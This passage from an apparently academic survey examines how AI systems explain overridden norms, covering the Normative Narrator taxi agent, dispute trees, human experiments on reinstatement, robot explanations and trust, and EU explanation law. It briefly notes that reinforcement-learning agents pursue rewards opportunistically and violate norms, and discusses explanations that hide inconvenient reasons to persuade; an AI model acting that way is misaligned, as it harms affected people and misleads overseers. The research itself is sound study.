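A third kind of explanation records how a program reached its decision. Neufeld and van Berkel's Normative Narrator does this for a taxi agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Such agents pursue rewards opportunistically and can violate norms in doing so.

The Narrator sits between the agent and its environment, a simulated maze. For each available action, a logic solver works out which facts and obligations would hold if the agent took it. The Narrator then counts the obligations each action would violate and lets the agent choose only among the actions with the fewest violations. If several actions tie and all violate a norm, it can compare the values that the violated norms promote. It can also penalize the agent during training for actions outside the permitted set.

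The taxi is rewarded for delivering passengers, but rain can turn into a hurricane. A hurricane counts as an emergency. Being at a shelter counts as being safe, and so does being at home if there is no flood risk. With a passenger on board, the taxi ought to be at the destination, and if it is not, it ought to head there. In an emergency, it ought to be somewhere safe, and if it is not, it ought to head for safety. The two destination norms promote the value Duty, and the two emergency norms promote Safety, which ranks higher.

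In the example, a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel, but it goes west. The explanation has two tiers, which Neufeld and van Berkel take from the argumentation theorist Ralph Johnson:

- The *illative* tier gives the reasons for and against each action. It lists the observed facts, what those facts count as, the obligations that apply and the number of violations.
- The *dialective* tier explains why the reasons for the alternative were not enough. It traces each fulfilled or violated obligation back to the norms and facts behind it, and adds the comparison of values if there was a tie.

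The trace shows that the taxi fulfilled its obligation to head for safety and violated its obligation to head for the destination. It had to head for safety because it was not yet safe, it had to be safe because there was an emergency, and there was an emergency because there was a hurricane. Going west would result in three violations, because the taxi would not be safe, at the hotel or heading for the hotel. Going east would also result in three, because the taxi would be heading for the hotel but not for safety. The values break the tie. Going east or north would promote Duty but oppose Safety, and going west would do the reverse, so the taxi goes west.

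Neufeld and van Berkel had to remove a permission from their full set of norms to create this conflict. The permission allows the taxi not to be at the destination in an emergency, which cancels its duty to be there. With the permission in place, going west would have caused one violation and going east two, so the taxi would have gone west without any comparison of values.

They tested the full set of norms on 100 episodes, using an agent trained for two million steps:

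| | Without the Narrator | With the Narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Average violations: be somewhere safe | 10.01 | 7.98 |
| Average violations: head for safety | 6.97 | 0.0 |
| Average violations: be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Average violations: head for the destination | 0.39 | 0.0 |

With the Narrator, the taxi always headed for safety when it had to, but it delivered far fewer passengers. According to Neufeld and van Berkel, the taxi sometimes waited so long at a safe place that the episode ended before it could pick up or drop off the passenger. The norms require the taxi to wait out a hurricane, so the drop in deliveries is partly due to compliance. The average number of violations of the duty to be at the destination also more than doubled.

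These figures measure how the Narrator changes the taxi's behaviour. Neufeld and van Berkel call its explanations understandable and illustrate them with the passenger's question, but they report no test with users. Each explanation also covers only one step. An agent may learn to violate a norm now to avoid more violations later, and explaining that choice would require comparing whole courses of action. Neufeld and van Berkel leave this and argument-based explanations to future work.

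### The principle behind the norm

The taxi passenger learns that Safety outranks Duty, which is closer to a justification than learning only that one rule beats another. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) includes such justifications in its definition of an explanation. The paper's system is for designers of autonomous vehicles, who have to show regulators and the public that a design complies with the law.

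Each important norm in the system rests on a legal or ethical principle, and the principles are ranked. An explanation for a conclusion contains the norms used in an accepted argument for it, the principles behind the last norms in that argument, and the same information for an argument that defends it. It also shows how these principles rank.

In one example, an autonomous car encounters a dog on the road. Braking hard would endanger the passenger, and swerving would mean hitting either a tree or a street lamp. The car ought to hit the tree. The explanation gives the principle that citizens' lives have the highest priority, which rules out braking, and the lower-ranked principle that an animal's life is worth more than property, which rules out driving on. It leaves out the manufacturer's own preference, which determines the choice of the tree over the lamp. Yu and Lu regard this as legitimate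 discretion, but the explanation only partly answers why the car should hit the tree.

Yu and Lu want explanations to include the reasons for rejecting alternatives, but their definition can leave out the decisive comparison. In another example, they imagine a future law that gives the only passenger in an autonomous car the responsibilities of a driver. Roger is such a passenger, so he must stay sober. A competing norm lets passengers drink, based on the principle that passengers do not bear a driver's responsibility, but it loses because that principle ranks lower. The explanation cites only the winning principle, that drivers must be able to control the car and watch the road. The definition covers the principles behind accepted arguments, so a defeated principle appears only if an accepted argument also relies on it. Adding the principles behind defeated arguments would fix this by showing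 Roger both of the principles that were compared.

### Overtaking without a dispute

With small adjustments, the first three methods can also explain the verdict in the stranded driver's case. The trace requires the danger-zone rule to promote a value such as Safety, the obstruction rule to promote a lower-ranked value such as Traffic Flow, and the bans on overtaking to be restated as duties to stay behind the other car.

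| Style | Why the driver may not overtake |
|---|---|
| Dispute tree | Drivers generally should not overtake. But this car appears obstructed, so they should. But it is also in a danger zone, so they still should not. |
| Minimal explanation | The car is in a danger zone, and drivers should not overtake a car in a danger zone. |
| Stable explanation | The car is in a danger zone, and nothing else about it that the rules mention could change the verdict. |
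| Solver trace | Staying behind fulfils a duty, because the car is in a danger zone. It violates a duty to overtake, because the car appears obstructed. Safety ranks above Traffic Flow, so stay behind. |

The minimal explanation is short and names the right rule, but it does not mention the obstruction, and the opposite duty has an equally good explanation. Ciabattoni and her co-authors do not rank norms, and neither road rule is more specific than the other, so their definition makes both overtaking and not overtaking obligatory. The obstruction and its rule explain the duty to overtake just as well as the danger zone and its rule explain the duty not to. If the danger-zone rule applied only to obstructed cars, it would be more specific and the conflict would disappear. The difference-making fact would then be "obstructed and in a danger zone, rather than merely obstructed", which directly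 answers the driver's question. Unlike the dispute tree, this method therefore treats an exception differently from an override by rank, though it can explain only the exception.

A program could instead use the ranking to find the surviving norms and then look for a minimal explanation among them, but the answer would be even less helpful. The general ban survives and is enough by itself, and the danger zone and its rule together entail that ban. The definition therefore selects the general ban alone, and the driver learns only that drivers should not overtake.

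The stable explanation includes the danger zone, which the dispute tree omits when no other fact is known, but it leaves out the obstruction and the ranking. It would have been most useful earlier, when the driver knew only about the obstruction. The obstruction alone is not a stable reason to overtake, so a stable explanation must add that the car is not in a danger zone. This would have shown the driver what could still reverse the verdict.

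Only the trace lists both duties and shows which one matters more. But the Narrator counts violations before it compares values, so "Safety ranks above Traffic Flow" affects the decision only when the counts are tied. If another minor rule required drivers not to hold up the traffic behind them, staying behind would violate two obligations and overtaking would violate one. The Narrator would then have the driver overtake the car in the danger zone, while the constraint hierarchy, with the new rule at the bottom, would still forbid overtaking.

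## Do these explanations make a system more trustworthy?

Researchers often justify work on explanations by saying that they build trust. For overridden norms, the argument has three premises:

1. A reversal that nobody explains erodes trust in the system.
2. An explanation makes people understand the reversal.
3. People who understand it can rely on the system when it is right and contest it when it is wrong.

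Fungwacharakorn and colleagues assert the first premise without a user study. Their theorem guarantees that a dispute tree exists, but it doesn't show that people can understand the tree.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because people have to see wrong verdicts as well as right ones. Suppose that 60% of drivers follow a correct verdict without an explanation, and 80% follow it when they see a dispute tree. If the tree also raises the share who follow an *incorrect* verdict from 60% to 80%, it has caused over-reliance, meaning that drivers trust the system more without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

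Trust is also different from trustworthiness. A dispute tree does not change the verdict it explains, so it can make a system more trustworthy only if readers notice a mistake and somebody corrects the rules or the recorded facts.

For ranked norms, the third premise fails in at least one case, which can be shown without an experiment. When the danger-zone and obstruction rules are tied in rank, the system can give the driver the usual dialogue for a prohibition that doesn't exist, and understanding every line won't reveal the mistake.

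### Transparency and persuasion

A transparent explanation, which describes how the system reached its verdict, does not necessarily persuade people to accept that verdict, and a persuasive explanation is not necessarily transparent.

In the stranded driver example, the second move of the dispute tree is about a situation where the car is only obstructed. A program that finds the verdict in a single pass down the ranks never works out what the rules would require in that situation. To build the tree, a program has to compute results for smaller sets of facts, and those results played no part in the original verdict.

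The dispute tree justifies the verdict without retracing the solver's steps. The justification is still accurate, because each move is a correct statement of what the norms imply given the facts it mentions. That is enough for a driver who wants to know whether the verdict follows from the rules, but an engineer looking for a fault in the solver needs a record of what the program did, such as the trace from the Normative Narrator.

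The extra computation could help find faults. If one program produces the verdict and a separate one builds the tree, a disagreement between the verdict and the tree's last move means that one of the programs has made a mistake. If the same solver does both jobs, the tree may justify a wrong verdict. Neither arrangement catches an incorrectly written rule, because the verdict and the tree are based on the same rules.

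Governatori and colleagues observe that transparency and justification in legal decisions both require explanations that cite norms. They add that judges are often reluctant to use AI tools, partly because the tools are opaque and partly because relying on them could undermine judicial independence. A dispute tree makes a tool somewhat less opaque, but it does little to protect judicial independence, since a judge who finds the tree convincing may be more inclined to defer to it.

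### Do people restore a defended argument?

Dispute trees rely on reinstatement, which means accepting an argument again once its attacker is defeated. Readers who don't reason this way will not be convinced by a tree, even if it is formally correct.

Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this with 20 people whom they approached in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. One of their six sets of arguments was about a car:

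- **A:** The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- **B:** The battery was changed today, so it is working.
- **C:** The garage was closed today, so the battery was not changed.

Participants rated how sure they were of A's conclusion, from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true), after seeing A alone, then A and B, then all three arguments. The average rating was 5.9 for A alone, fell to 4.0 when B attacked it, and rose to 5.2 when C attacked B. Reinstatement therefore recovered only about two thirds of the lost confidence. In Dung's theory, A is simply accepted both when it stands alone and when C defends it.

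Rahwan and colleagues suggest that one objection, even a refuted one, may prompt people to think of others. A may also fail to recover completely because people still give B some weight. In their study, a separate group of 18 people rated B's conclusion, and argument C lowered their average rating only from 5.1 to 4.1, where 4 means "as false as true". C left these people in doubt about B, which the formal theory rejects outright.

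In a second study with 47 people, some participants saw two defenders of A that contradicted each other, such as "Cody is a rabbit, so he is not a bird" and "Cody is a cat, so he is not a bird." The grounded extension accepts nothing here, because the two defenders attack each other. But people's confidence in A recovered as much as it did with a single defender, whether or not they preferred one of the two. The frameworks for ranked norms avoid this mismatch because they have no cycles.

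Rahwan and colleagues conclude that software that argues with people may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer, but should be ready to answer any objection the user raises. This is good advice for persuading people, but following it would make an explanation less transparent. A dispute tree has to include every attack on the proponent, so it will sometimes show readers objections they had not thought of, which lowers their confidence. The stranded driver already has the obstruction in mind, so the tree answers an existing objection. But someone who knew only about the danger zone, and was content to stay behind the other car, would be less confident after reading the same tree.

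### Later experiments

In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the first study online with more people. They recruited 130 volunteers for each of three experiments and analysed data from the 103, 96 and 110 who finished.

In the first experiment, the average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 after B and C, so the partial recovery is a stable finding. The second experiment presented all three arguments at once, to test whether the surprise of a new objection had damaged confidence. This made no significant difference, and the average was 5.12. This suggests that it may not matter much whether a system reveals the moves in a dispute tree one by one or shows the whole tree.

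In the third experiment, participants first read the general statements behind the arguments, such as that a car will halt if its battery isn't working and that nobody can change a battery while the garage is closed. They then saw the arguments one by one. Their ratings were higher both before and after the objection, though the gap between the two remained. Showing users the rules in advance might therefore raise their confidence in a verdict, even when the verdict is wrong.

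Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these numbers. Arguments A and B contradict each other about the battery, and readers can't tell from the text which is right, so some participants may have seen a mutual attack where the experimenters intended a one-way attack. Participants may also have drawn on their own knowledge of cars. The same ambiguity could affect the overtaking dialogue. "It is obstructed, so overtake" and "it is in a danger zone, so don't" look like equally strong reasons, and the dialogue doesn't include the ranking that places one above the other. Researchers could easily test whether adding one sentence about the ranking makes readers more willing to accept the last move.

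A larger study had much worse results for reinstatement. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) showed each of 1,048 people in Britain and the United States one set of three arguments. In the neutral version, argument A was that it won't rain today. B attacked A on the grounds that there are clouds, and C attacked B on the grounds that those clouds are cumulus and don't produce rain. Another version, about natural and lab-produced water, appealed to people's preference for natural things. Some participants also saw a diagram of the attacks.

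Participants rated the strength of each argument from 1 to 5. The researchers counted an answer as following reinstatement if the participant rated C at least as strong as A, and A stronger than B. Depending on the group, only 10.3% to 16.5% of people gave such an answer, and the diagram did not significantly change this. In the neutral group without a diagram, the average rating was 2.30 for A (the defended argument), 3.16 for B (the objection that C refuted) and 4.14 for C.

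This contradicts the earlier experiments less directly than it seems to, because Rahwan and colleagues asked how likely a conclusion was, while Petrović and colleagues asked how strong an argument was. Someone can believe that it won't rain and still think "it's not going to rain today" is a weak argument, because it gives no reason. Petrović and colleagues suggest that this missing reason may explain their result. They also note that each person saw only one scenario and that a programming error made the four groups very unequal in size.

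Their result is still a warning for the overtaking tree, which starts from the same kind of claim. "Drivers generally should not overtake" has no justification, while the moves after it cite an obstruction and a danger. Readers may well find the danger-zone move convincing and the root weak, even though the whole tree formally defends the root. The diagram's failure to help is also relevant, because a dispute tree is itself a diagram of attacks. Petrović and colleagues suspect that people need to learn how to read such diagrams, since participants in an earlier study that did find a benefit had first completed a tutorial and several tasks.

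Discussion may also help. In *Reasoning on conflicting information*, Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) studied 130 students at the University of Luxembourg in groups of three to five. The students first drew arrows to show which argument attacked which, then marked each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. For each task, they answered alone, discussed it with their group, then answered alone again.

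The 45 students with the simple three-argument pattern were fairly good at identifying which arguments attacked which. Their decisions matched the theory 83% of the time at first and 89% after discussion. They found it harder to work out which arguments to accept as a result. Their most common first answer was to accept the defended argument, but the spread of answers did not differ significantly from guessing. After discussion, acceptance was still the most common answer, and the spread did differ significantly from guessing.

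This is encouraging for explanations given as dialogue, though the students talked to one another and not to a machine justifying its own verdict. The 45 final answers are also not independent, because they came from only 15 groups whose members had just tried to agree.

These experiments used arguments without an explicit ranking. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren asked people to evaluate plain-English arguments that included preferences, and found that the participants' answers matched the formal theory in most cases. This suggests that people can follow arguments that mention preferences, although the dialogues for ranked norms leave preferences out.

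These findings cannot establish whether reinstatement is a correct rule of reasoning. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are generally poor at reasoning with probabilities, yet nobody rejects probability theory for that reason. The researchers still think a good theory of reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people. Arguments and objections probably qualify, but reinstatement comes less naturally than the formal theory assumes.

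### When a robot gives its reasons

Other studies measure trust directly. They concern robots that explain themselves, often after a conflict or a refusal, and none uses dispute trees.

In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robotic partner led participants into a hazard. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Admitting an error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that the researchers measured. Explaining a deliberate choice repaired the partner's perceived ability but not its perceived benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

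An override by rank is much closer to a choice than to an error. If people react to it in the same way, a good explanation may convince them that the system works as designed without convincing them that its designers cared about their interests. Much would depend on the ranking. The stranded driver learns that the rules put safety first, which is easier to forgive than ranking it lower.

Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) used questionnaires and interviews to study trust when a user and a robot are in conflict over how to perform a task. The robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust, but giving users more control increased it. The null result suggests that designers could put their effort elsewhere, though it does not prove that explanations are useless. A dispute tree may explain a decision to a driver, but it does not give the driver control if there is no way to challenge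 the ranking.

People seem to want explanations to mention norms. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) gave participants commands that violated a norm, exceeded the robot's capacities, or did both to varying degrees, and asked which response they preferred. The results suggest that a robot should consistently mention the norm when it refuses, but mention its limited capacity only in some contexts. This favours explanations that name the danger-zone rule over those that report only the facts. However, the study measured preferences, and the explanations people prefer may not be the ones that help them catch errors.

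Giving a reason can also reduce trust. Vonasch reports an experiment in which a human or a robot offered people a cookie and two dollars, and justified the offer by saying that it had eaten cookies with friends. People found this reason implausible when the robot gave it. They imagined more hidden drawbacks, such as bad intentions, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often.

A dispute tree for norms is unlikely to contain a statement like "I was in a hurry to get you home safely", but a program that turns trees into fluent sentences could add one. It sounds friendlier than "the danger-zone rule ranks above the obstruction rule", but it isn't true of a solver.

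### Giving reasons in a simulated society

In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh used a framework called Exanna to study what happens when many agents give reasons for departing from norms. They used simulated agents and no human participants.

In the guiding example, an office worker named Bella isn't wearing a mask because there is no risk of infection in the office and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice cares about health, so Bella mentions only the lack of risk and keeps her skin condition private. An Exanna agent similarly takes the rule behind its action and removes any private fact unrelated to its own values or the observer's.

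The simulation had 200 agents who moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. Half of them valued only health and half only freedom. Each agent decided whether to wear a mask and gave its reasons to anyone it met. The observer added the reported facts to its own beliefs and accepted the reasons if it would then have chosen the same action. Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies, with ten runs of 30,000 steps for each:

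| | Agents share everything | Agents share their rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Average payoff (from −3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld | 0% | almost 0% | 25% |
| Departure from the agent's own goal (from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The difference in acceptance is two percentage points, which is statistically significant because the runs varied so little. It may not come from the reasons alone. Exanna agents whose reasons were rejected became more willing to give up their own goals, for instance by wearing a mask with a colleague when they preferred not to. Others will accept an agent's reasons more often once the agent does what they want.

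The simulation compares giving complete reasons with giving selected ones. All three societies exchanged reasons, so it can't show that giving reasons is better than giving none. The simulated observers also believed every fact they heard and knew what the other agent valued, whereas a person might wonder what Bella was leaving out.

Choosing which reasons to show a user is defensible as a way to protect privacy, but it could also hide an inconvenient reason. When one norm overrides another, a system might tell each user only about the rules that user already likes. A driver who cares about safety would hear about the danger zone, and one in a hurry would hear something else. Both explanations could be true and persuasive, but neither driver would learn how the system ranks safety against delay.

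### What the law requires

European Union law sets a standard for explanations that doesn't depend on whether they increase trust. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions such as credit assessments. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her creditworthiness too low.

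The court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

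To see how a dispute tree would fare, imagine a lender with three rules of the same form as the road rules. It generally refuses credit, it grants credit to applicants with a steady income, and, most important of all, it refuses applicants with an unpaid debt. An applicant with both a steady income and an unpaid debt would read:

- We generally refuse credit.
- But you have a steady income, so we should grant it.
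- But you also have an unpaid debt, so we should still refuse.

This explanation is short and easy to follow. Its second line gives the outcome without the debt, so the applicant can see how different data would have changed the result. It also helps that the court rejected step-by-step descriptions, because a lender therefore need not retrace every operation of its solver.

The dialogue doesn't fully satisfy the phrase "actually applied", because it omits the ranking, which is one of the principles the lender applied. Adding that the debt rule outranks the income rule would probably fix this. A defence that someone composes afterwards from principles the system never used would fail more seriously, however convincing it was. A tree built from the lender's own rules at least avoids that.

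Some trees would clearly fail. If the unpaid debt is the only fact on file, the tree contains only "we generally refuse credit", with nothing about the applicant's data.

The second duty comes from Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. It applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those for credit scoring and university admissions. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, the person affected can demand clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. They have this right only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

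Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone the rules for high-risk systems, including the rule that classifies them. Article 86 depends on that classification, so the right it grants could apply to no systems for a time.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a program that applies ranked norms. Its recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people, but include logic-based systems that infer conclusions from encoded knowledge. A constraint hierarchy has features of both, since people write and rank the norms and the solver infers which ones are overridden.

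Where the article does apply, a dispute tree would supply some of the main elements of the decision: the decisive facts and, with an added sentence, the ranking. It would not describe the system's role. The rejected applicant also needs to know whether the lender's staff reviewed the verdict, whether they could have overruled it and what else they considered, and the lender's norms and facts don't include that information.
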